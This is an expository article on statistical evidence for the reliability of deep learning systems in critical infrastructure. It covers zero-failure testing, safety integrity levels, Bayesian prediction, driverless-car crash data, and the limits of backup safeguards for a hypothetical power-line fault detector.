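# Testing deep learning systems for rare failures, and what testing tools can contribute to safety assurance in critical infrastructure

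## Deep learning, critical infrastructure and the evidence that safety requires

A deep learning system is software that includes at least one neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers whose values come from data rather than from a programmer. Such systems recognise images, transcribe speech and forecast the weather, and engineers have begun to use, or at least propose, them for power grids, water works and railways. Testing one means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. This works well enough for ordinary cases, but it can miss rare failures, which are wrong outputs that appear only under conditions so infrequent that normal test data contain few or no examples of them. A rare failure hardly matters in a program that sorts holiday photographs, but a device that disconnects damaged power lines needs to act only a few times a year, and a failure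 on one of those occasions can be very expensive.

### How a neural network computes and learns

The basic unit is the neuron. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. The result is the neuron's activation. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a ReLU neuron has weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 0.2, the inputs 2 and 0.4 give a sum of 1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the activation is 0.8. If the second input rises to 1.5, the sum drops to −0.3, so the activation is zero and the neuron has no influence on what comes after it.

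Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection* (Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a network small enough to go through in full. It uses measurements from one point in a simulated 110-kilovolt grid to detect whether there is a fault, such as a short circuit, anywhere in that grid. The input is a 50-millisecond window of three currents and three voltages, each sampled 480 times, for a total of 2,880 numbers. These go into a layer of 256 neurons, followed by a layer of 128 and then a single output neuron. A final function maps the output to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of a fault. If this value exceeds a chosen threshold, the output is classified as a fault. The network has 770,561 weights and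 biases in total.

Nobody sets those numbers by hand. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them with the help of examples that carry the right answer, here about 75,000 windows from simulations. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right answers. For every weight, one can calculate how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes it by working backwards through the layers. The training program then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

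new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

It does this again for the next batch of examples, and so on for thousands of steps. (Most training programs use some refinement of the rule, but the idea is the same.)

The gradient can also be computed with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. It then gives the small change to the input that would raise or lower a given activation fastest. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) used this gradient to build a testing tool.

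### Why a good average says little about rare failures

By comparison, a conventional protective relay might apply a rule such as "disconnect the line if the current stays above 1,200 amperes for 20 milliseconds". An engineer can read the rule, see that it will miss any fault that draws less than 1,200 amperes, and work out whether such faults can happen on that line.

Conventional programs can hide rare failures too. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program that fails for one input value out of roughly four billion, which random tests would almost never hit. But a reviewer who reads the code line by line will eventually find that value. A neural network has no such line to find, because it performs the same kinds of multiplication and addition for every input, and whatever separates a fault from a normal load is spread over hundreds of thousands of weights. Their matching example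 for networks is an image classifier that tells faces from cars and mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. If the test images include no clowns, the error stays hidden.

The usual check is to split the available data at random, train the network on one part and report its average accuracy on the other. Pei, Wang and colleagues point out in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* that a test set chosen this way often covers few unusual cases or none. Suppose that some condition makes up 0.1% of the data and the network is wrong every time it occurs. In a test set of 10,000 inputs, that means about ten errors, and if everything else is right, the accuracy is about 99.9%. Another network may get the same score with ten errors scattered over unrelated borderline cases, without having any condition under which it always fails. With a test set of 1,000 inputs, there is a 37% chance (0.999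 to the power of 1,000) that the condition does not turn up at all, in which case the first network scores 100%.

The small fault detector shows that an average score can hide a large rise in false alarms. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues trained a copy of it at each of eight measuring points and tested each copy at the other seven. The F1 score, a common average that reflects both missed faults and false alarms, was 0.730 where the copies were trained and 0.734 elsewhere. But the share of healthy windows that the network flagged as faults rose from 9% to 34%, and to 91% in the worst pairing. The F1 score barely changed because the share of fault windows that the network missed fell from 40% to 32%. The network is deliberately plain and not a good detector, so the effect may not be as large in better designs. However, the masking comes from the way the F1 score combines the two kinds of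 error, so a better network would not remove it.

### Three roles in critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose loss would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy, such as electricity, water, transport, communications and nuclear plants. It can also be described by the functions that have to keep working rather than by facilities, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lists 55 of these, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) judge in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to several of these systems, but it does jobs with very different consequences. A neural network can advise an operator, control a process, or protect against an accident.

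Advising operators is probably the easiest use of deep learning to accept. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances the country's electricity supply and demand, has a solar forecasting tool called Quartz Solar in its control room. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) reports that the tool is 2.8 times as accurate as earlier forecasts and halves large errors. The project uses deep learning and, according to NESO's *PV Nowcasting*, aims to find out whether better forecasts would let the operator keep less generating capacity on standby. A bad forecast can leave the grid with too little standby capacity, but people and other equipment can still prevent a blackout. Utilities in the United States also use AI to forecast demand and prioritise maintenance. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising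 power demand — from AI*, reports that outputs nobody can audit are holding back wider use.

A controlling system acts without waiting for a person. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several AI agents from the automation company Yokogawa run the unit that removes acid gases, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). The agents learned by trial and error in a simulator. Yokogawa then connected them to the plant's production control system so that its existing safety functions stayed in place, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*. In South Korea, the state company K-water (2025) describes automatic control of all eight of its water treatment processes. Both cases document systems in a controlling role, but they do not clearly show that the systems use deep learning. Neither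 account of the Fadhili plant calls the agents neural networks, and the models K-water names are of older types, such as collections of decision trees.

In May 2026 the Japanese railway company Kintetsu began full operation of a protective camera system at a level crossing in Kyoto Prefecture. If the system detects a person in danger behind the lowered gates, it automatically triggers the emergency alarm to alert nearby trains, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Railway Firms Adopt AI Safety Systems at Crossings* (2026). Jiji Press describes the system as "AI" but does not name the kind of model. In safety engineering, a demand is an occasion on which a protective function has to act. A review of about 80 days of data from Kintetsu's trials found seven cases of people who stayed inside a crossing or could not get out at once. If each case counts as a demand, the rate is roughly 30 a year.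 The rest of the time, the system only has to avoid raising false alarms.

### How safety engineers state a requirement

How failures should be counted depends on the system's role. A controller runs continuously, so the natural measure is dangerous failures per hour. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* describes a dangerous failure as one that leaves the system unable to carry out its safety function correctly. For a protective function that is idle most of the time, engineers prefer the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not act correctly when needed.

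IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts requirements into four safety integrity levels, or SILs, and each level has a band for each measure. Industries have their own versions, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 61513 for nuclear power. The per-hour column applies to functions that work continuously or face more than one demand a year, and the other column applies to functions that face one demand a year or fewer.

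| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

A function that works continuously may fail dangerously about once in 11 years at the lenient end of SIL 1, and about once in 114,000 years at the strict end of SIL 4.

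Meeting a number is only part of what the standard demands. It also sets requirements for the development process and for redundancy, and the reason matters for neural networks. Failure rates of this sort suit hardware, which wears out and breaks at unpredictable moments. Software does not wear out. A trained network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so one may wonder where a probability comes in at all. It comes from the inputs. If somebody knew how the network fared on every kind of demand, the calculation would be

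probability of failure on demand = sum over all kinds of demand of (share of demands of that kind × chance of failure on that kind)

The share of each kind of input depends on where the network is used. Engineers call the full set of these shares the operational distribution. A network's probability of failure can change when it is moved to another site, even if its weights stay the same.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a broad claim, such as "this device protects the line adequately", and breaks it down into narrower claims until each rests on something a reviewer can examine, such as test results, a proof, an operating record or an analysis of what happens when a sensor breaks. "At most one failure in 1,000 demands" would be one of these narrower claims, and the reviewer would ask what supports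 it. British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster.

### A network that protects a power line

Suppose a grid company installs a neural network on a high-voltage line. The network receives the currents and voltages as a stream of short windows. When a fault occurs, it must trip the circuit breaker to disconnect the line. Real faults occur about ten times a year. The company's target is at most one failure in 1,000 demands, or one missed fault in a hundred years on average.

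The SIL labels don't fit this target well. As a probability of failure on demand, 0.001 is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3, but ten demands a year is too many for that column to apply. In the column for failures per hour, 0.01 missed faults a year is about 0.0000011, which is only SIL 1. The target is easier to reason about when stated in terms of demands, because the company wants to know whether the next fault will trip the breaker.

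Accuracy per window is useless here because faults are so rare. If each fault lasts a tenth of a second, the line is faulty for one second a year, and a network that never trips is right 99.999997% of the time. Protection engineers therefore count missed trips, which let a fault continue, separately from false trips, which disconnect a healthy line. The target of one in 1,000 covers only missed trips, so false trips would need their own limit.

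Research on such detectors is plentiful, but most of it relies on simulation. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 119 studies in *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* and found high accuracy on simulated data but little validation under real conditions. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) made the comparison closest to the invented line in *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems*. They tested three learned detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line, setting each detector's threshold to allow about one false trip per 1,000 healthy windows. All three scored above 0.999 on a standard overall measure, the chance that a random fault window ranks above a random healthy one. Once a fault had fully developed, a method based on decision trees missed 0.007% of windows, a neural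 network missed 0.008%, and logistic regression, a much simpler statistical model, missed 1.99%.

On a count of whole faults, which is closer to a count of demands, logistic regression failed to trip within 40 milliseconds in 0.23% of cases. That is more than twice what the invented target allows, even though the detector's overall score was nearly perfect. The neural network had no such failures. This is a good result, but the test conditions were fairly easy. The measurements were ideal and synchronised across eight locations, fault resistances were at most 10 ohms, and there were no switching operations or other disturbances that could pass for a fault. Missed windows were most frequent at the highest resistances in that range, so detection may be worse above 10 ohms. The result also depends on the threshold. When only one false trip was allowed per 100,000 healthy windows, the neural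 network's share of missed windows rose from 0.008% to 3.1%.

The target of one failure in 1,000 demands determines how rare a kind of fault can be and still matter. Suppose one fault in a hundred on the company's line is of an unusual kind, perhaps a broken conductor lying on dry ground, and the network always misses it but catches everything else. The network's probability of failure on demand is then 0.01, ten times the target, even though this kind of fault occurs only about once in ten years. To meet the target, the network cannot always miss any kind of fault that makes up more than a thousandth of the total. At ten faults a year, a kind that makes up exactly a thousandth occurs about once a century.

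## What a record without failures proves

Suppose the network on the company's line has tripped the breaker at every fault in its first year. That is a good start but weak evidence that the network meets the target of at most one failure in 1,000 demands. A network that misses one fault in 100, ten times as many as the target allows, still has a 90% chance of getting through ten faults without a miss (0.99 to the power of 10). So the company has to work out how long a clean record must be to support the claim that the network meets the target.

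### The zero-failure test

Let p be the probability of failure on demand. Each demand goes well with probability 1 − p. If the demands do not influence one another, the chance that n of them all go well is

(1 − p)^n

A network with p = 0.001 gets through 1,000 demands without a failure 37% of the time. A test of that length is too easy, because many networks slightly worse than the target would pass it too. The remedy is to lengthen the test until a network right at the limit would pass with a probability of at most a, where a is a small number such as 0.05. Solving (1 − p)^n ≤ a for n gives

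n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Statisticians call 1 − a the confidence, so a = 0.05 means 95% confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and the formula reduces to a rule of thumb: about 3/p clean demands for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%.

| Limit on p | Clean demands for 95% | Clean demands for 99% | Years on the line for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 30 |
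| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 300 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3,000 |

At ten faults a year, the company would need three centuries of faultless service on that one line.

Here, 95% confidence means that a network exactly at the limit would have a 5% chance of passing the test. It does not mean that a network which has passed is 95% likely to meet the target, because that also depends on how likely it was to meet the target before the test. Even a network with p = 0.0001, ten times better than required, has a 37% chance of failing at least once in 4,603 demands and therefore not passing. To have a 95% chance of passing, a network would have to fail only about once in 90,000 demands.

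### When a failure occurs during the test

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a real case with the same target. A utility wanted to show its regulator that the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor would fail at most once in 1,000 demands. It planned to run 5,000 realistic demands, generated by its own simulator, and see no failures. During the discussions, somebody asked what should happen if the software did fail on one of them.

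If the test simply goes on and nobody touches the software, the calculation has to allow for exactly one failure as well as none:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ a

For p = 0.001, this raises the required total from 4,603 to 6,636 at 99% confidence, and from 2,995 to about 4,740 at 95%. But a regulator will not accept a protection system with a known fault, so the utility would have to repair the software and test it again. The obvious rule is to repeat the original test from the beginning, which looks strict because the software gets no credit for the demands it handled before the failure.

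Littlewood and Wright point out that the rule can be too lenient, because it also leaves out earlier failures. A utility that repairs and retests often enough will eventually pass, whatever the true value of p. They calculated the length of the second test assuming that, before any testing, every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If the first test ends with a failure on demand 1,000, the repaired software needs 5,635 further demands without a failure. If the first demand fails, it needs 6,634. A failure near the end of the first test instead shortens the second, which can be as short as 2,033 demands.

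They prefer a target stated as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failures in the next 46 demands. This initially takes about as many failure-free demands, but if a failure occurs at any point, the second test is always longer than the first. They acknowledge that no version of their calculation covers a repair that makes the software worse. This is a serious gap for neural networks, because the usual repair is more training, which can change any of the weights.

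### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

For a system that runs continuously, the record is measured in hours instead of demands. If the system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), and the required failure-free record is ln(1/a)/λ hours. For one failure per billion hours, the strictest rate in the SIL 4 range, that is 3 billion hours at 95% confidence, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

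Civil aviation uses this figure for catastrophic failures, and it is less extreme than it looks. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) notes that it still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked through the ways in which one might try to get around the arithmetic. Both were at NASA, and their example was a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running many copies side by side helps, but not enough: with 10,000 copies, the average wait for a single failure is 114 years. (They were equally pessimistic about combining several separately written programs, because no feasible test can show that the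 programs fail independently.)

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models. Developers repeatedly test a program until it fails and then repair it, so failures become less frequent as errors are removed. A growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to try to predict a reliability that nobody has observed. They used data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first repair and 0.08% after the sixth, and the points in between lay roughly on a straight line on a logarithmic scale. At ten inputs a second, the target for the flight is about 3 failures per million billion inputs. The extended line reaches that level once 23 errors have been removed, but the 23rd error is by then so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running. (The match with the figure for the zero-failure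 test is a coincidence.) For the other five programs, the time was between 45,000 and 680,000 years. All of these figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early and developers remove them, so the remaining faults are those that rarely cause failures. In one set of large conventional software systems, they report, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

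Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. The testing time depends on how often the system receives an input in service and how quickly a tester can run one. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system with ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one with a single input a month needs 16 days. They set such cases aside because a system that slow is not usually a real-time system, and checking each answer may take far longer than a tenth of a second. The exception matters a great deal for protective functions, though, because real faults on the company's line are rare and a simulator can produce thousands of them in a day.

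The requirement not to trip a healthy line is different because it applies continuously. If the company tolerates one false trip per line every ten years, it needs about 30 years without a false trip on one line, or a few months on a hundred similar lines, to be 95% confident that the network meets this limit.

### What a clean record predicts

Operators usually care less about a bound on p than about what will happen next. Littlewood and Strigini answered that question with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the evidence. Take an observer with no idea of the rate, who treats every value of λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the updated belief about λ has the density t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over this belief gives

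chance of surviving another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so an observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds on another 1,000. The chance of no failure is 99% over the next ten hours but 10% over the next 9,000. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure to give even odds on a billion more.

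The formula for demands is almost the same. After n demands without a failure, the chance that the next m also go well is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Ten clean years on the company's line, or 100 demands, therefore give about an even chance of ten more clean years. For a 99% chance of one more clean year, or ten demands, the company would need a record of 989 clean demands.

Littlewood and Strigini accept in principle that engineers are not so ignorant and have good reasons to expect a carefully built system to work. But the test adds so little evidence that confidence must come almost entirely from the prior belief. If an observer is to finish a 1,000-hour test with even odds that the system will run for a million hours without failure, they must have expected close to a million before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. If a development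 method has produced a good enough system in each of n projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next project will succeed. Five successes out of five give 86%, which is far from near-certainty. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence somewhat. They advised designing plants so that no software has to be that reliable, and cited British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

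Nearly twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message but objected to readers who credited them with a fixed limit such as 0.0001. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence someone can collect about it, and some limits had moved. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests affordable, so the doubt shifted to the simulator and to the test oracle, which decides whether an output is right. Requirements had also become harder to demonstrate. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B reactor two decades earlier. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) made the related point that spelling out the probabilities can turn an outlandish claim into a provable one, usually a more modest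 one that needs additional evidence.

### What the numbers take for granted

The formula holds only if the tests follow the operational distribution, the demands are independent, the system does not change, and somebody notices every failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that real programs break such conditions so often that many published reliability figures deserve no confidence. They write about software in general, but neural networks raise particular problems for each condition.

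One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. It starts on 1 March 2016, runs for 35,040 hours without an error and fails the next day, the first leap day in its record. A test designer tries to prevent such gaps by sampling from the operational distribution. For the reactor software, the designers first chose a type of accident at random, such as a pipe break, and then details such as its size and location, all with probabilities meant to match real operation.

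The grid company could do the same with the type, place and electrical resistance of a fault, but it would have to estimate how common each kind of fault is. Suppose broken conductors on dry ground make up one in 100 real faults but only one in 10,000 simulated ones. A network that always misses them will pass the test of 2,995 simulated demands 74% of the time, even though its real probability of failure on demand is at least 0.01.

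Even a correct list of fault types may not be enough for a neural network. The network reads raw samples, and its output may depend on features that nobody thought to vary, such as the noise in the simulated sensors. If the training data and test data came from the same simulator, both have the same gaps. The small fault detector described earlier raised far more false alarms when moved to another measuring point, even within the same simulated grid.

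Littlewood and Wright argue that demands on a reactor can reasonably be assumed independent, because real demands are far apart and the plant restarts in between. The assumption is weaker for power lines, where one storm can cause several similar faults within an hour. Daniels and Tudor are more concerned about programs that keep state between runs. For example, a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536 can succeed 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A plain network with fixed weights is better in this respect because its output depends only on the current window, but some networks do keep a memory, and the software around any network can contain a counter. A more common problem with networks is that people count overlapping inputs as separate tests. A 50-millisecond window that slides along one recording can yield hundreds of test inputs, but they overlap almost completely and all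 come from a single fault, so they count as one demand in the formula.

The requirement that nothing change is the hardest to meet in practice. According to Daniels and Tudor, any modification restarts the count unless the developers can justify keeping the old data. For a conventional program, they can sometimes do this by showing that the change affects only one isolated module. Retraining a network usually changes most of its weights, so its developers cannot make the same argument. A company that retrains its network every year with the latest faults would never record more than ten demands per version on one line.

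Finally, a failure counts only if someone notices it. When the network misses an ordinary short circuit, a backup relay will probably trip and leave a record. If the network misses a conductor lying on dry ground, the backup may miss it too, because the fault draws very little current, and the log will then contain neither a failure nor a demand. If the company notices only half of the failures, the required number of clean demands doubles from 2,995 to 5,990. The share it notices is hard to know, particularly when the network and its backup tend to miss the same faults.

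### Moderate targets are within reach

The impractical test counts all come from extreme reliability targets. Ashmore (2014) argues for measuring what can be measured in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, a paper from Britain's defence research laboratory. Showing at 99% confidence that software fails no more than once in a million demands takes about 4.61 million tests without a failure. A simple automated set-up for a control algorithm already in service ran 320 tests a second on one processor core, with most of that time spent checking the answers. At that rate, 4.61 million tests take four hours. Ashmore does not put much faith in the exact result, but an estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough to show which part of a larger system needs improvement. Daniels and Tudor report that an annex to IEC 61508 gives similar numbers for software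 that already has an operating history. For a protective function, the annex requires 4,600 demands without a failure to support SIL 2 and 460,000 to support SIL 4, at 99% confidence.

The company's target is well inside this range. In the study of the 90-kilovolt line described earlier, the neural network tripped in time for every one of 9,022 simulated faults. According to the formula, that supports a limit of about one failure in 3,000 demands with 95% confidence, three times better than the target. But it does so only for faults like the simulated ones, with low resistance and ideal measurements. More simulated faults of the same sort would lower the number without widening its scope. (Methods that steer the tests towards likely failures can reduce the count too, and they have the same limitation.)

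Ashmore also mentions programs small enough to test on every possible input. For example, a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags has 134 million possible inputs, which a 32-core computer can test within a day. The small fault detector takes 2,880 numbers at a time, so it cannot be tested exhaustively.

### Credit for earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows more about a system than that it passed a test without failures. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge, but a full one requires a probability for every possible value of the failure probability p, which hardly anyone can honestly supply. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a belief that the assessor can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that p is at most 0.0001". The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

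In this case the least favourable prior puts the 90% exactly at 0.0001 and the other 10% just above the limit of 0.001, where an inadequate network is hardest to catch. After n clean demands, the remaining probability that the network misses the target is

0.1 × 0.999^n / (0.1 × 0.999^n + 0.9 × 0.9999^n)

This falls below 5% at n = 830, compared with 2,995 for the plain formula. The result also describes this particular network, which the plain formula cannot do. But the reduction disappears if the initial belief is weak. An assessor who starts only 50% sure needs 3,270 failure-free demands.

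Under the rule for development methods above, justifying the 90% would take eight earlier networks, built in the same way and all known to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Establishing that for one network takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. For conventional software, a natural starting belief is instead that the program may contain no errors at all, and Littlewood and Strigini, in their 2011 article, treat good development practice as evidence for this. Such a belief seems hard to defend for a network with hundreds of thousands of learned weights. Conservative Bayesian inference is therefore most useful to a company that already has a strong record with very similar networks, which few companies have.

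### What driverless fleets have added

Even a large fleet, which gathers experience much faster than a single machine, can take years to show that failures are rare enough. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, assuming it was similar to the human rate, the same cars would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before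 the cars went on sale.

The miles have since been driven, although mostly by a commercial taxi service. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, reports that the total had reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 55 fewer crashes, which implies that about 3 occurred instead of the expected 58. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

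These are the company's own comparisons, but an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies because they do not publish their mileage.

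For serious injuries, then, a fleet has done what looked impossible in 2016. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. At the national rate, we would expect about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of 95% confidence. Waymo's comparison also counts deaths and serious injuries together. When the safety researcher Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated, Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that its calculations still hold and agree with those of 1993. Ladkin is right about the arithmetic, but the number of miles has grown. The cars drove most of those miles after entering service, so the figures could not have justified the decision to put them on the road. The figures also cover several years of changing software. Waymo decides on each new release through a separate safety process and uses the crash data as a check afterwards.

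A grid company could collect this kind of evidence with less risk by installing the network on 300 lines without connecting it to the breakers. The existing relays would do the tripping, and the company would compare the network's decisions with theirs after every fault. At ten faults per line, this would yield 3,000 demands in a year, just enough for the target at 95% confidence. With 30 demands a year per level crossing, as at Kintetsu's, it would take about a hundred crossings. The network would have to stay the same for the whole year, and engineers would have to check the recordings for faults that the relays also missed.

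The result would also apply to the 300 lines as a group, not to each line. If a local peculiarity of one line makes the network fail about once in ten years, there is roughly a 90% chance that no such failure will occur during the trial. That line would then go into service with a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, ten times the target.

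## Safeguards that are seldom called on

The company would not normally rely on the network alone. If the network misses a fault, a conventional backup relay should trip the breaker a moment later. If the network misses one fault in 1,000 and the relay catches 99% of those, only one fault in 100,000 gets past both. But somebody has to show that the relay catches 99% of the faults the network misses. At ten faults a year, it already takes about 300 years of real service to show at 95% confidence that the network meets its own target. Evidence about the relay would build up even more slowly, because the relay is needed only when the network misses a fault.

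For a given probability of failure on each demand, a system that is seldom called on is more likely to get through its whole service life without failing. Bertolino and Strigini (1998) calculated this chance in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*. A nuclear protection system with two demands a year has 60 in 30 years, so even with a probability of failure on demand of 0.001 it has a 94% chance of never failing. A critical system in a million cars is used on about 3 billion trips in ten years, and even if it fails only once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in the whole fleet is 5%. A seldom-used function can therefore have a modest reliability target, but its operators learn very slowly whether it meets that target.

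### Better controllers leave less evidence

A neural network that controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks might make a dangerous error twice a year, and a separate program must catch 99% of these errors. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence requires the program to catch 299 errors in a row, which would take about 150 years. If engineers cut the network's error rate to a tenth, it errs once every five years, and collecting the same evidence takes about 1,500 years. On the company's line, a network that just meets its target misses one fault per century, so collecting this evidence for the backup relay would take almost 30,000 years.

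With a better controller, the safeguard can catch a smaller share of errors, but showing that it catches enough takes about as long. Suppose the waterworks can tolerate one uncaught error in 50 years. If the controller makes two errors a year, the safeguard must catch 99% of them. If it makes one error in five years, 90% is enough, and 29 caught errors would show that, but they would take 145 years to occur. The wait is always about three times the tolerated interval between uncaught errors, however the work is divided between controller and safeguard. So if the evidence comes only from waiting for errors, the waterworks could just as well watch the two together as a single system. To claim the full benefit of the better controller, one uncaught error in 500 years, it would need to wait 1,500 years.

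Changing the controller can also change the safeguard's catch rate. Suppose the safeguard catches 99% of the controller's errors, and retraining removes nine-tenths of all the errors, every one of which the safeguard used to catch. The safeguard then catches only 90% of the remaining errors, and the number of uncaught errors is unchanged. If retraining also introduces a few new errors that the safeguard cannot detect, the plant becomes more dangerous.

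Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, examined this problem for autonomous vehicles with a learned controller and a separate monitor that triggers emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective. Further training could even make the vehicle as a whole less safe while making the controller safer on its own. A monitor's catch rate with one version of the controller is therefore weak evidence of its catch rate after the controller is retrained.

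### Proof tests and injected faults

Engineers had to deal with rare demands long before neural networks, and they did not wait for accidents. They use proof tests, which exercise a protective device on purpose at regular intervals to find out whether it has broken since the last test. If a device breaks at a constant rate and only the test reveals it, a broken device goes unnoticed for half the interval on average, so

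average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval / 2

A breaker mechanism that sticks once in 50 years has a probability of failure on demand of about 0.01 with yearly tests and 0.0008 with monthly ones. Engineers can calculate these figures without observing a real fault, as long as they know the failure rate from many similar breakers.

The method works because hardware changes. Software faults are present from the start, as Butler and Finelli (1991) point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. The company can play a recorded short circuit into the network's inputs every month and check that the breaker opens. This will reveal a broken wire, a dead power supply or a corrupted weight. Repeating the test reveals nothing new about what the network learned, so for that purpose a hundred repetitions count as one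 demand.

Fault injection is more useful for testing a safeguard, because it supplies the missing errors. The company could block the network's trip signal during 299 simulated faults and check that the backup relay trips each time. That might take an afternoon instead of 30,000 years. For hardware, engineers can usually list the ways a part can fail, such as a sensor that sticks at one value or a contact that welds shut, and inject each of them, but there is no such list for a learned rule.

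But the 299 faults are probably not the ones that the network would miss. Suppose half of the network's real misses are broken conductors on dry ground, which the relay cannot detect either, but only one in 1,000 of the injected faults is of this kind. A relay that catches only half of the network's real misses then has a 74% chance of passing. Injecting faults that the network has actually missed would make the test more realistic, but a good network supplies few of them, and the one in the study of the 90-kilovolt line would have supplied none. A tool that searches for failures could find more, though not necessarily in the same proportions as in service.

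### When both miss the same faults

The calculation at the start, one in 1,000 times one in 100, is correct only if the second number is the right one. The rule is

P(both miss) = P(network misses) × P(relay misses, given that the network misses)

The relay is exposed to every fault and can log whether it would have tripped, so the company can estimate how often it misses faults in general. It is harder to estimate how often the relay misses the faults that the network misses. The two rates are equal only if the relay's failures are independent of the network's, and there is good reason to doubt that, because some faults are hard for any detector.

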